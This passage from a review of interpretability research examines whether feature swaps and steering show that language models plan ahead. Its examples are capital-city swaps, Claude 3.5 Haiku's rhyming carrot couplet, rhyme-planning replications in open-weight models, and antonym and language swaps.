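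*ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same four researchers, automates the grouping, and its results suggest that a group's label may not predict what steering it will do. On the Austin question, steering each of a dozen groups on its own left "Austin" at 99 per cent or more. Some of these groups, such as "Atlanta Georgia capital", had no obvious relevance to the question, but "state capital names" was also among them. Steering two other groups did displace "Austin", but mostly with formatting marks and fragments rather than another capital.

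### From Mars to Earth

The swap has also worked with image inputs. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained per-layer transcoders for Gemma-3 (4B). They traced the prompt "This is the planet" with an image of Mars and then with an image of Earth. In the Mars run, they suppressed the middle-layer features for Mars's appearance and activated those they had found for Earth. The later-layer features and the output both changed from Mars to Earth.

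The later features change as one would expect from the Mars graph. In that graph, purely visual features feed a later feature that responds to both the planet's appearance and its name, and that later feature drives the answer.

The evidence is thin, however, because Yang and colleagues describe only one example and don't report how strong their edits were or how often they worked. They also ran the edits on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, not on the original model. If the transcoders had learned a route from image to name that the original model doesn't use, the swap would have worked just as well.

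### Where in the sentence the model uses the state

Some comparisons change the place in the prompt without changing anything inside the model. Researchers can trace the same sentence about Dallas and about Oakland and check whether "California" appears where "Texas" was. Birardi and Paulo used test sentences for grouping in a similar way, varying the words and observing which features responded. Such comparisons are a good way to check labels and whether a graph's structure carries over between prompts. They show that the model represents the state, but not that it uses the state to find the capital.

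Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found a case where this difference matters. They worked with the text side of Gemma-3 (4B) and used no transcoder. Their units come from the Jacobian lens, a method for reading the model's internal vectors as words. For each layer, the lens estimates how a small change in the vector affects the final output, averaged over many texts. The direction for "Texas" is the change that, on this average, most raises the score of the word "Texas". To swap the state, they calculated

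new vector = old vector − c × (Texas direction) + 4 × |c| × (California direction)

where c is the amount of the "Texas" direction in the old vector. This removes "Texas" without making it negative, and adds four times as much "California".

They kept only questions that the model answered correctly, which were 25 of 46 about US states and 30 of 51 about other countries. The swap at the city's name gave the new capital for 92 per cent of 40 pairs of US states and 98 per cent of the country pairs. Random edits never worked. Swapping the city itself in the same way, such as Dallas for Oakland, worked less often, at 65 and 85 per cent respectively. City features also did worse than state features in Birardi and Paulo's experiments, which used a different model and different units. If the models relied mainly on a memorised link from city to capital, one would expect city swaps to work better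 than state swaps.

"Texas" is also readable at the last word of the prompt, "is", from layer 23 onwards, but the same swap there gave the new capital for at most 8 per cent of US pairs and 22 per cent of country pairs. On the Dallas question, it made the model output "California". By that point the model has apparently finished using the state to look up a capital, so it outputs the new state instead. A diagram of which words are readable would show "Texas" in both places, but not that the swap has different effects there.

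A high success rate for the swap is compatible with a strong shortcut. In 77 per cent of the country questions, the capital became readable at the last word no later than the country did, as Zahedi and colleagues would expect from a memorised link. In the US state questions, the state usually became readable before the capital. Yet the swap worked slightly more often for countries than for states.

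Their failures show that the result can depend on the choice of unit. In simpler prompts that name a country and ask for its capital, a swap at strength 2 worked for 73 per cent of pairs. For antonyms and translations it almost never worked, even though replacing the whole vector at that word with one from another prompt succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time. The model was using the information in that vector, but the lens had no good direction for words with many meanings. An experimenter who had tried only the swap could have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use the word.

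## Does injecting a different planned word change the line Claude 3.5 Haiku writes?

Injecting a different planned word changed the line in most of the poems that Lindsey and colleagues tested. When they injected features for "green" at the end of a couplet's first line, the model usually wrote a second line ending in "green". The model had to write several other words before reaching the one the edit was meant to change, whereas in the capital swaps it produced the new answer immediately.

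The experiment therefore tests whether the model picks its rhymes in advance. A model that produces one token at a time could improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and looking for a word that fits only at the end. It could also plan, choosing the last word first and composing the line to suit it. Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation and, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

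### The carrot couplet

The prompt is a request for a rhyming couplet and includes the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" when it outputs the most likely token at each step.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph backwards from "rabbit" and found important parts of the circuit on the line break, a separate token before the second line. If the model had improvised, features for the rhyme and features for the meaning should have come together at the last word instead. Features on the word "it" activate a group for the rhyming sound, which activates features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Those features then promote "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

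The "rabbit" features seem to be the ordinary ones that respond when the model reads about rabbits, not features reserved for planning. At that point the text has mentioned a carrot but not a rabbit, so the features could be active by association and have no effect on the line. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in several open models, but changing the information there had almost no effect on the rhyme.

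### Changing the last word

In the first set of tests, Lindsey and colleagues fixed the second line up to "His hunger was like a starving" and let the model finish it. They made every edit at the line break and expressed injection strengths as multiples of a maximum activation.

| Edit at the line break | Strength | Leading completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | −10 | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
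| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | −10 | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% |
| Suppress the "it" sound | −10 | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
| Suppress the "it" sound, inject an "ee" sound | −10 and 10 | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit", inject "green" | −15 and 15 | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% |

Before the edit, "habit" already had nearly all the probability that "rabbit" did not, so any edit that removed "rabbit" and little else would make "habit" the most likely word. Its rise to 95 per cent is therefore not very surprising, but it does show that an edit at the line break can remove one candidate and spare the other.

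Suppressing the rhyming sound reduced the "rabbit" and "habit" features to less than a tenth of their normal activation, as expected from the graph. The model then named other animals that might be starving but don't rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers also injected the "ee" sound, it named animals that end in that sound. This second experiment is the closest parallel to replacing Texas with California, because the edit supplied only a sound and the model had to find a word that matched it and suited the sentence.

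"Green" is an awkward way to end a line after "like a starving", and the model sometimes added a noun so that the word would fit. The three most likely completions all end in "green" and have a combined probability of 41 per cent.

*Planning or Improvisation?* criticises the poem study for not documenting its steering strengths. The diagrams of these tests do label the strengths, but they are 10 or 15 times a maximum activation, far outside the normal range.

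### Moving the edit along the text

Lindsey and colleagues then repeated the "green" edit at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green". The probability that the line would end in "green" rose only when they edited the line break.

It is unsurprising that suppression works only at the line break, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there. But "green" is not part of the couplet, so its features could be injected just as easily at any token. Injecting them at the words of the second line still had no effect, even though those words are closer to the rhyme.

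*Planning or Improvisation?* separates three claims that this result can seem to establish together: that only one position matters, that this position is the line break, and that the model stores a plan there. The first claim is compatible with improvisation, because if the one effective position were the token just before the rhyme, the edit might be directly changing the prediction of the next word. An edit at the line break, by contrast, can affect the last word only through attention or through the words written in between.

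The test by position therefore supports the second claim, though it covers only one couplet. The evidence for the third claim comes from the graph, which shows "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break without any intervention. The location is also plausible because Lindsey and colleagues found in several of their case studies that the model stores important information, such as whether a request is harmful, on line breaks and punctuation marks.

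### The words before the rhyme

A model could represent the last word of a line in advance without that word affecting the rest of the line. Planning in the full sense has a forward part, representing a later word and so writing it, and a backward part, choosing the words before it so that it fits. Hanna and Ameisen later looked for both in Qwen-3 models.

To see whether Claude works backward from a planned word, Lindsey and colleagues traced a second graph, from the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In this graph, the same "rabbit" features on the line break promote a group of comparison features, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a" and make "like" more probable.

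The researchers then cut the second line back to "His hunger was" and suppressed "rabbit" at strength −10. The model's continuation changed from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit", and the words before the rhyme changed to suit the new ending. If the "rabbit" features had mattered only at the last word, the model would still have written "like a starving" before a different last word.

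The result of suppressing "rabbit" meets a demanding definition of planning from *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025). The definition requires an early feature that represents a later word. Suppressing that feature must change the next token, change at least one token before the later word, and remove the later word from the output.

### Rewriting the whole line

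In the next tests, the model wrote the entire second line itself. Lindsey and colleagues sampled 500 lines for each edit and recorded the last word of each.

| Edit at the line break | Strength | Most common last words |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | −10 | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | −10 | it 30%, no other word above 1% |
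| Suppress the "it" sound | −10 | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3% |
| Suppress the "it" sound, inject an "ee" sound | −10 and 10 | glee 14%, see 5% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit", inject "green" | −10 and 5 | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |

Injecting "green" worked much better here than when the model had only the end of the line to write, although the injection was a third as strong. This is expected if the model writes towards the injected word, because it now has a whole line to prepare for it. One sampled line describes someone who "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green".

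The samples also complicate the account of "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues describe "rabbit" as the model's preferred plan, and the model does end the line with it when taking the most likely token at each step. But "rabbit" is only the third most common ending among sampled lines. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", lines ending in "habit" fell from 34 to 26 per cent, a larger drop than chance would readily produce in samples of this size. Lines ending in "it", such as "So with his beak, he quickly nabbed it", became more common instead. The replacement of "rabbit" by "habit" therefore depends on the model having already written "His hunger was".

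About a third of the unedited lines end in "it", and suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" hardly changed that share, so the two planned words the researchers identified don't account for those lines. The model may have had another plan that the CLT did not capture, or it may have improvised, since repeating "it" after a verb that sounds like "grab" is an easy way to rhyme.

The printed samples give mixed evidence on whether the edits changed the planned ending or just made a word more or less likely anywhere in the line. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model still wrote "The rabbit knew he really craved it", so the edit did not keep the word or the subject out of the line. But in the "green" test, some lines that end in other words contain "green" earlier, as in "delighted by its orange-green sheen". Counting how often the injected word appeared before the end of the line would help settle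 this, but the published results give only the last words.

The edits also seem to have had side effects. All six lines printed for the unedited model begin with a capital letter, while all twelve printed for the two tests that suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" begin in lower case. Nine of those twelve start with "de", as in "delighted", "debating" and "delicious". Neither the missing capitals nor the repeated openings have anything to do with the rhyme. Claude's tokenizer represents capitalization with a separate token, which would normally come straight after the line break, so the edit probably disturbed what the model was about to write next as well as the line's ending.

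### Twenty-five other poems

All the tests so far use one couplet. Lindsey and colleagues also injected either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and they report that the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. Few of these lines would have ended in either word by chance, so the injection had an effect.

The 70 per cent figure is a rough estimate. If the researchers generated one line for each combination of poem and word, it represents 35 lines out of 50, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 56 to 81 per cent. They also describe injecting the new word but don't mention suppressing the words the model had originally planned, so the test may not have been a full swap.

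They print four of the poems as examples of success. The last words are as follows.

| First line | Second line, unedited | With "green" injected | With "rabbit" injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| light | night | green | rabbit |
| fall | all | green | hare |
| delight | might | green | rabbit |
| Claude | flawed | green | rabbit |

One of the lines shown as a success for "rabbit" is "Soft and slow like a timid hare". It fails the measure that Lindsey and colleagues state, because it doesn't end with the injected word. Either they counted more generously than their description suggests, in which case the rate for the exact word is below 70 per cent, or the example should not be in the list.

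### A word or a concept

The "hare" line suggests that the injected "rabbit" features stand for the animal, and that the model chooses a name for it only at the end. If the features stood for the word itself, with its spelling and sound, "hare" would be a strange result. The words before the ending in another couplet, about boxes of books, also fit this reading. The model wrote that the stories make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit", so the injection brought in what rabbits do as well as what they are called.

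The "green" features look more closely tied to a word. Lindsey and colleagues found them in a different poem and note that they respond to "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. In the resampled carrot lines, the most common endings after "green" were "sheen", which rhymes with it, and "red", another colour. Both were rare, and a line that already contains "green" might end in either without any plan.

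The difference between planning a word and planning a concept matters in a rhyming poem, because "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and "hare" doesn't. If the model planned only the animal, it would have to find the right sound later. The carrot graph contains features for the rhyming sound, for an "ab" sound in the middle of the word, and for saying "rabbit" in particular, which could do this. A single output of "hare" can't show how often the model plans a meaning rather than a word, but it is a reason not to describe the injected features as simply a planned rhyme word.

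None of the eight edited lines in the table rhymes, whereas all four unedited lines do. Anthropic's summary likewise describes the "green" line in the carrot couplet as sensible but no longer rhyming. The model evidently doesn't enforce the rhyme once a strong candidate for the ending is in place. In the graph, the rhyme has its effect earlier, by determining which candidates become active on the line break, and an injected word bypasses that selection. But the model may also check for rhyme at the end of the line, and the injection may have been strong enough to override that check.

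However, the rhyme does not depend entirely on the planned words. With "rabbit" and "habit" both suppressed, the model still ended 30 per cent of its lines in "it", and occasionally ended them in words such as "bit" and "hit". The rhyming sound was still active and could influence the last word without the planned words. When the researchers suppressed the sound itself, the model used words that echo "grab", such as "blabber" and "grabber".

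### Whether the model normally plans

The injections show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use an end word that is set before the line begins, but not how often it chooses one in advance on its own.

Evidence about the model's normal behaviour has to come from features that are active without an injection, and from what happens when researchers suppress them. This evidence is good for the carrot couplet. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, the two words together ended 56 per cent of unedited samples, and suppressing both features almost eliminated those endings. But the published suppression tests all use that couplet.

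Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the CLT may have failed to capture these features in the other poems, in which case the model plans in more than half of all the poems, and perhaps in almost all of them. They also suggest that the model may not always plan, which would mean it improvises a good share of its rhymes. The poem study's results don't favour either explanation.

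A good rhyme is not evidence that a model planned it. Nainani and colleagues gave the same carrot prompt to Gemma-2 (2B), a much smaller model, and it completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no feature that met their definition of planning, and the features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last word.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model "often" activates candidate words before it writes a line. Anthropic's summary makes a stronger claim, that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead". The experiments support this claim for some couplets, over the length of one short line.

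A test that doesn't rely on the CLT could help choose between the two explanations. Researchers could take poems in which no planned word was found and replace the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem that has a different rhyme. If the new line took on the other poem's rhyme, the model was storing something there that the CLT had missed. Only Anthropic can do this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object in *What's the plan?* that the original evidence is a few persuasive examples from a closed model that nobody else can reproduce, and they used open models instead.

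## Do rhyme swaps reveal planning in open-weight models?

Rhyme swaps show that several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, carry a rhyme forward from one line to the next, but not that they write the whole second line to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen ran the main experiment on five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, the swap changed the rhyme in about 40 per cent of lines, but the words before the rhyme suited the new ending no better than the original words did. Maar and colleagues used a different test and did find lines that lead up to their rhymes, though the two results conflict less than they seem to.

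### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen define the two parts of planning causally. A representation inside the model must cause the model to produce a particular word or concept later than the next token (forward planning), and must also cause the model to write earlier words that make that word or concept fit (backward planning).

Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent Austin as soon as it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the Austin representation also helped produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

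Many earlier studies accepted weaker evidence of planning, namely that a probe could predict a later word. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal vectors. But if a model only ever counted 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output many steps ahead even though the model planned nothing. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

Hanna and Ameisen asked Llama-3 (8B) and the Qwen-3 models to continue a short story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe at the last token of the prompt predicted fairly well which of four common animals would appear. They then replaced everything the model had computed at that token with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and most of the time the animal didn't change. The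 stories also showed little sign of backward planning. For example, one model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would suit almost any animal.

### Swapping the rhyme in Qwen-3

Qwen-3 (32B) wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the five smaller models each wrote second lines. Using new first lines made the models less likely to recite couplets from their training text. The last words were checked for rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary. Without any edit, the 14B model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or about 80 per cent if only the vowels had to match, as in "craze" and "page".

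Hanna and Ameisen swapped features that represent sounds rather than words. Qwen-3 uses separate features for the vowel and final consonant of a rhyme such as "-ayed", instead of one feature for the whole rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen selected a feature only if the ten tokens that activated it most were short, no more than five were the same word, and at least seven started with the same vowel or ended with the same consonant. This fixed rule seldom selected a wrong feature but missed a fair number of right ones.

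At the end of a couplet's first line, the researchers multiplied the activations of that line's rhyme features by −3. They also injected the rhyme features of a randomly chosen couplet with a different rhyme, at 7 times their original activations. The model then wrote the second line.

In the 8B and 14B models, about 40 per cent of the lines took the new rhyme, or up to about 60 per cent if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme. The features clearly influence the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen intervened only on couplets that the model had rhymed correctly, so the 40 per cent looks a little closer to the models' ordinary rhyming rate of 60 per cent than it should. Some of the vowel matches must be coincidences, since English has only about fifteen vowel sounds.

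This is a modest kind of forward planning by their definition. The model has just read the word it must rhyme with, and the edit changes its representation of that word's sound. A model that generated the line without preparing for the rhyme, and retrieved the sound only at the end, would also produce the new rhyme. The stronger claim, that the model prepares for its ending, therefore needs evidence from the words before the rhyme.

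### Testing whether the line fits its new ending

Those words did change. In the 8B and 14B models, lines written during the swap diverged from the original line earlier than unedited lines sampled with some randomness did. In the two smallest models, the swap changed the wording no more than random sampling did.

But a strong edit could change the wording without making it any more suitable. Hanna and Ameisen therefore tested the fit separately:

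1. The model writes a second line normally, and another with the swap in place.
2. The experimenters remove the last word from both lines.
3. They apply the swap again, and the model supplies a last word for each line.
4. They count how often that word has the new rhyme.

Suppose the rhyme in one of the study's couplets, "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid", is swapped to "-ight". A model that planned backward might then begin the second line with something like "Hope flickers like a candle in the" (an invented example), which leads naturally to "night". The original "Hope flickers where the shadows" does not. With the swap applied in both cases, such a model should produce the new rhyme more often after the words it wrote for that rhyme than after the original ones.

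It found the new rhyme about equally often after either line. The 8B and 14B models did only slightly better with the lines written during the swap.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion. When Hanna and Ameisen gave the model a line written during the swap and then switched the swap off, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. So a line written while the model was being pushed towards one rhyme could still end quite easily in another. After the original lines the figure was close to 100 per cent, but they point out that they had selected these couplets because the model rhymed them, so the higher figure may not mean that those lines suited their own rhymes better.

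The test could miss weak backward planning, because reapplying the swap pushes the model towards the new rhyme whatever the line contains, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. But more than half the swapped lines had failed to take the new rhyme, so a well-prepared line had plenty of room to help.

### How Qwen-3 finds its rhymes

Hanna and Ameisen traced up to 100 successful couplets per model, and the graphs for the larger models show why the middle of the line matters so little. The model begins the second line with hardly any reference to the rhyme. A few tokens before the end, features that respond near the end of a line of verse become active. They cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line and copy the rhyming sound forward. Features for that sound then stay active until the model produces a matching word.

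Interventions support this account. When the experimenters activated the near-end features at the start of the second line, every model except the smallest rhymed more than two tokens early. Sometimes a model kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the same features in couplets that had all rhymed before cut the rhyme rate to below 20 per cent, but the lines remained fluent.

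Because the graphs hold attention fixed, Hanna and Ameisen separately tested the step in which the model attends back to the first line. They identified the five attention heads (units that each copy information between positions) whose attention to the end of that line depended most on the near-end features. Redirecting just those heads made the models rhyme much less often, though suppressing the features had a larger effect.

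This is closer to improvisation than to the planning that Lindsey and colleagues described in Claude. The model encodes that a rhyme is due and where to find the sound, but it starts selecting a word only when the line is nearly over.

### Planning over a few words

A minority of the Qwen-3 (14B) graphs contained a different kind of feature, which promotes one particular word and is active before the model outputs it. Hanna and Ameisen call these "say X" features. They tend to appear when the rhyme word needs a short lead-in. For example, a "say 'night'" feature is active before the model outputs "in the night".

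To see whether such features shape the words before X, the experimenters activated them at 3, 5 or 7 times their original values while the models continued fragments of simple children's stories. In one story a girl saw a cat "and started to follow it", but with the "night" feature boosted, she saw a cat "in the night". Boosting "dream" produced phrases such as "had a recurring dream". In these cases the model supplied a fitting phrase around the word as well as the word itself.

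That result was uncommon. An output counted as a full success only if it contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words, and at most 10 per cent of outputs did all three, even in the 14B model. People judged the adaptation by eye on a sample, so the figure is approximate. Hanna and Ameisen are quite unsure whether the features belong to a general planning mechanism.

The evidence for planning is better when the model has to prepare only one word, as in the choice between "a" and "an". Features for the coming noun influence that choice. Qwen-3 (14B) chose "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a".

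They also ran a real swap on Chinese measure words, which stand between a number and a noun, much as "head" does in "four head of cattle". The right measure word depends on a noun that the model hasn't yet written. For every pairing of ten sentences, the experimenters suppressed the features for one sentence's noun and injected those for the other's. The measure word changed to the expected one in about 20 per cent of cases in the smallest model and 52 per cent at best, and the rate generally rose with model size. Ten sentences is a small sample, but in this experiment, unlike the couplet ones, changing the later word led to a suitable change in the word before it.

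Like Qwen, Gemma-2 (2B) can plan over short ranges. It improvised the carrot couplet, but Nainani and colleagues found that it met their definition of planning in some programming tasks. When it wrote code to sort a list by each item's second element, a feature for the upcoming "1" (the index of that element) affected the punctuation that came before it. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket early and leave out the "1".

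### A test that finds backward planning

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, without transcoders. For each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ight", they averaged the model's internal vectors over 85 first lines with that rhyme. They subtracted one family's average from another's to get a steering vector, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In nearly all of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

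The researchers test for backward planning by removing the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second. For example, a model must complete "And stood for years, enduring every", which originally ended in "trick" to rhyme with "brick". If the planned rhyme had no influence on the earlier words, the model should produce a word from the right rhyme family only by chance. All 23 models did so more often than chance. When the researchers repeated the test on lines written during steering, the new rhyme family appeared nearly as often as the original family had for unsteered lines.

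Maar and colleagues conclude that planning of this kind is universal, occurring even in models with 1 billion parameters. This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, but the tests measure different things. In the Qwen-3 test, the model could still get the rhyme from the first line and the swap. Maar and colleagues removed every source except the line itself, so their test could detect even a slight lean towards one rhyme.

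A line could also pass their test because of its last few words alone. They traced how Gemma-2 (9B) carries out its rhyme plan and found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect word choice only towards the end. In four couplets, copying the steered outputs of those two heads alone recovered between 59 and 93 per cent of the steering effect. In the "brick" couplet, steering changed "every trick" to "sun and rain" and could leave "And stood for years, enduring" unchanged. Like Qwen's "in the night", "sun and rain" is a short phrase built around a rhyme.

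Subject matter may also account for part of the result. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness, so the second line may end in "bright" because of the topic rather than the sound. Maar and colleagues' chance level, the average frequency of the other rhyme families, doesn't remove this effect. The effect should be smaller in the steered lines, because the vectors average over many last words, but a vector built from "-ight" lines could still carry over some of their meaning.

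Together, the two studies suggest that open-weight models often fit the last phrase of a line to its rhyme. Neither gives good evidence that the models choose an ending before they begin the line.

### Where the model keeps the rhyme

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, only edits at the line break changed the ending. Ma and Rui looked for a similar position in 14 open-weight models. They replaced the model's whole internal state at one token, in every layer, with the state from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Each percentage below comes from 100 lines, 20 for each of five prompt pairs.

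| Model | New rhyme, last word replaced | New rhyme, line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 75% | 2% |

The high figures for the last word aren't evidence of planning. Replacing the model's whole state at "fright" with its state at "fear" is much like changing the word in the prompt, so any model that can rhyme should switch to rhyming with "fear".

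Gemma-3 (27B) was the only model of the 14 that used the rhyme information at the line break. Replacing the last word's state at a single layer changes the rhyme in the early layers but stops working around layer 30, just as replacing the line break's state begins to work. Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed only what those heads copied from the last word, 57 per cent of lines took the new rhyme, compared with 63 per cent for the best single-layer replacement of the whole state.

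Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked in Gemma-3 (27B) and in Gemma-2 (9B), which Ma and Rui didn't test. In the 9B model, they did something close to the original feature swap. They used a sparse autoencoder, which is similar to a transcoder but breaks down the model's internal vector instead of an MLP's output. It contained one feature for words that rhyme with "night" and another for words that rhyme with "deep". For a first line ending in "weep", they added the "night" direction at the line break and subtracted the "deep" one. The model then used the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 lines. They give this figure for only one couplet, but it shows that features on the line break can control a rhyme in an open-weight model.

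The line break could still just relay the rhyme sound. If five heads copy the sound of "fright" to the line break and later heads read it from there, the model has stored the sound it must rhyme with but has not necessarily selected "night". The carrot graph for Claude gave stronger evidence of planning because it contained features for two particular words.

### A replication that moved

Two small models at first seemed to reproduce the line-break result. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported a "planning site" in Gemma 2 (2B) and Llama 3.2 (1B). The Gemma prompt was a four-line poem with only its last word missing. At each token in turn, Jacopin suppressed features for the expected "-out" rhyme and injected one for "around". The probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million except when the intervention was at the final token, where it reached 46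 per cent.

Jacopin corrected the interpretation in a note added in July 2026. The edit works at the token just before the rhyme, and edits at the line break have no effect on the rhyme, so the result is compatible with improvisation.

The follow-up study, *Planning or Improvisation?*, then had the models write the whole last line, with the edit at the line break before it. In Gemma 2 (2B), the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme didn't change to match it. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still ended in the poem's own rhyme. The edit strongly affected the next token but had no lasting influence on the ending.

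The study also replaced Gemma's whole internal state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the edit, a difference that could be due to chance. This test didn't use a transcoder, so missing features can't explain the failure.

### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku looks different

Size probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic hasn't published the number of parameters in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it is probably much larger than most of these models, and both rhyming and the effect of the swap increased with size in Qwen-3. But Gemma-2 (9B) can be steered at the line break, while the larger Llama-3 (70B) showed almost no effect there, so something in a model's design or training must also matter.

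The swaps also differed in whether they replaced a planned word or only a rhyme sound. A model that plans "rabbit" can build the line towards that word, for example with a comparison to a hungry animal. A sound like "-ayed" belongs to dozens of unrelated words, so it is hard to prepare a line that suits them all. The Claude results hint at the same difference. Far more lines ended in an injected "green" than in the most common words with an injected "ee" sound, though counting rarer "ee" words would narrow the gap.

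The experimenters' choice of what to swap may not fully explain this, however. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer a couplet towards either "night" or "light", they could shift a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2 (9B) and 50 in Gemma-3 (27B), less than they achieved with whole rhyme families. This was not a strong test, because they had only a handful of suitable prompts from which to build the vectors, but it suggests that these models store a sound at the end of the first line more readily than a word.

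Transcoder quality probably explains part of the gap in forward planning. When Ma and Rui replaced the whole state at the last word, Qwen-3 (14B) produced the new rhyme in 63 per cent of lines, compared with about 40 per cent for Hanna and Ameisen's feature swap. The prompts differed, but the selected features may well have carried only part of the rhyme information. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, the highest probability of the injected word ranged from 85 per cent with one CLT to under 0.001 per cent with others, although the models differed too. Poor transcoders are much less likely to explain the inactive line break, since Ma and Rui also found it inactive without using transcoders.

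The reported success rates also measure different outcomes. Lindsey and colleagues' 70 per cent is the share of lines that ended with the injected word, while Hanna and Ameisen's 40 per cent is the share of lines with the right sound. Neither rate measures whether the model wrote the rest of the line to fit the ending.

For Claude, the closest comparison to the Qwen-3 test of fit comes from the carrot couplet. Injecting "green" worked much better when Claude could write the whole line than when most of it was fixed. In Qwen-3, the freedom to rewrite the line made almost no difference. This contrast is the best reason to think that Claude does something Qwen-3 doesn't, but it rests on one couplet and one unusually awkward ending. Gemma-3 (27B) would be a good model for a larger test, because it uses the line break as Claude does and anyone can run it.

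## Can the operation, the word and the language be swapped separately?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the operation, the word and the language can be swapped separately, at least for one request. Lindsey and colleagues had the model complete a request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They then replaced the features for one part of the request at a time with features from another prompt. Each time, the answer changed to match the new part, while the other two parts kept their effect. Researchers working with open-weight models have mostly tried to change only the language, with weaker results.

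These experiments test whether the model builds its answer from parts it can recombine, and whether it uses the same parts in every language. It could instead have learned opposites separately for each language, linking "small" to "big" in English and "petit" to "grand" in French.

### The proposed circuit

The French prompt is *Le contraire de "petit" est*, followed by an opening quotation mark, and the model completes it with "grand". The other two prompts mean the same thing.

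The three graphs have the same outline. Features for "small" are active on the adjective, and features for antonyms are active at the last token, just before the answer. Together they lead to "say large" features, which don't belong to any one language. Other features respond to signs of the language, such as an opening quotation mark in French or the start of a French document, and lead to features that produce the French word for "large". Lindsey and colleagues call the three parts the operation (finding an antonym), the operand (the word it applies to) and the language.

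If the parts are separate, we can work out in advance what each swap should do to the French prompt.

| Part exchanged | Change | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | "grand" |
| Operation | antonym to synonym | a French synonym of "petit" |
| Word | "small" to "hot" | the French for "cold" |
| Language | French to Chinese | the Chinese for "large" |

If the model had a separate set of opposites for each language, the operation and word swaps should fail, because Lindsey and colleagues took the replacement features for both from English prompts. Features that served only English would do nothing in a French or Chinese sentence, or would produce an English word.

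### From antonym to synonym

The antonym features are in the model's middle layers. To find replacements, Lindsey and colleagues traced the English prompt *A synonym of "small" is* and found a similar group of synonym features at the same depth. They then inhibited the antonym features in each of the three original prompts and injected the synonym features. The model gave a suitable synonym of "small" in all three languages.

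The "say large" features became less active, as expected, while features earlier in the circuit didn't change. The lack of change isn't evidence for the circuit, because an edit in the middle layers at the last token can't affect earlier layers or earlier words.

The researchers injected the synonym features at 6 times their activation on the donor prompt, which they acknowledge is unnaturally strong. The edit began to work at about 4 times the donor activation in each language. This similarity favours a shared mechanism, since there is no particular reason to expect three separately learned sets of opposites to have the same threshold.

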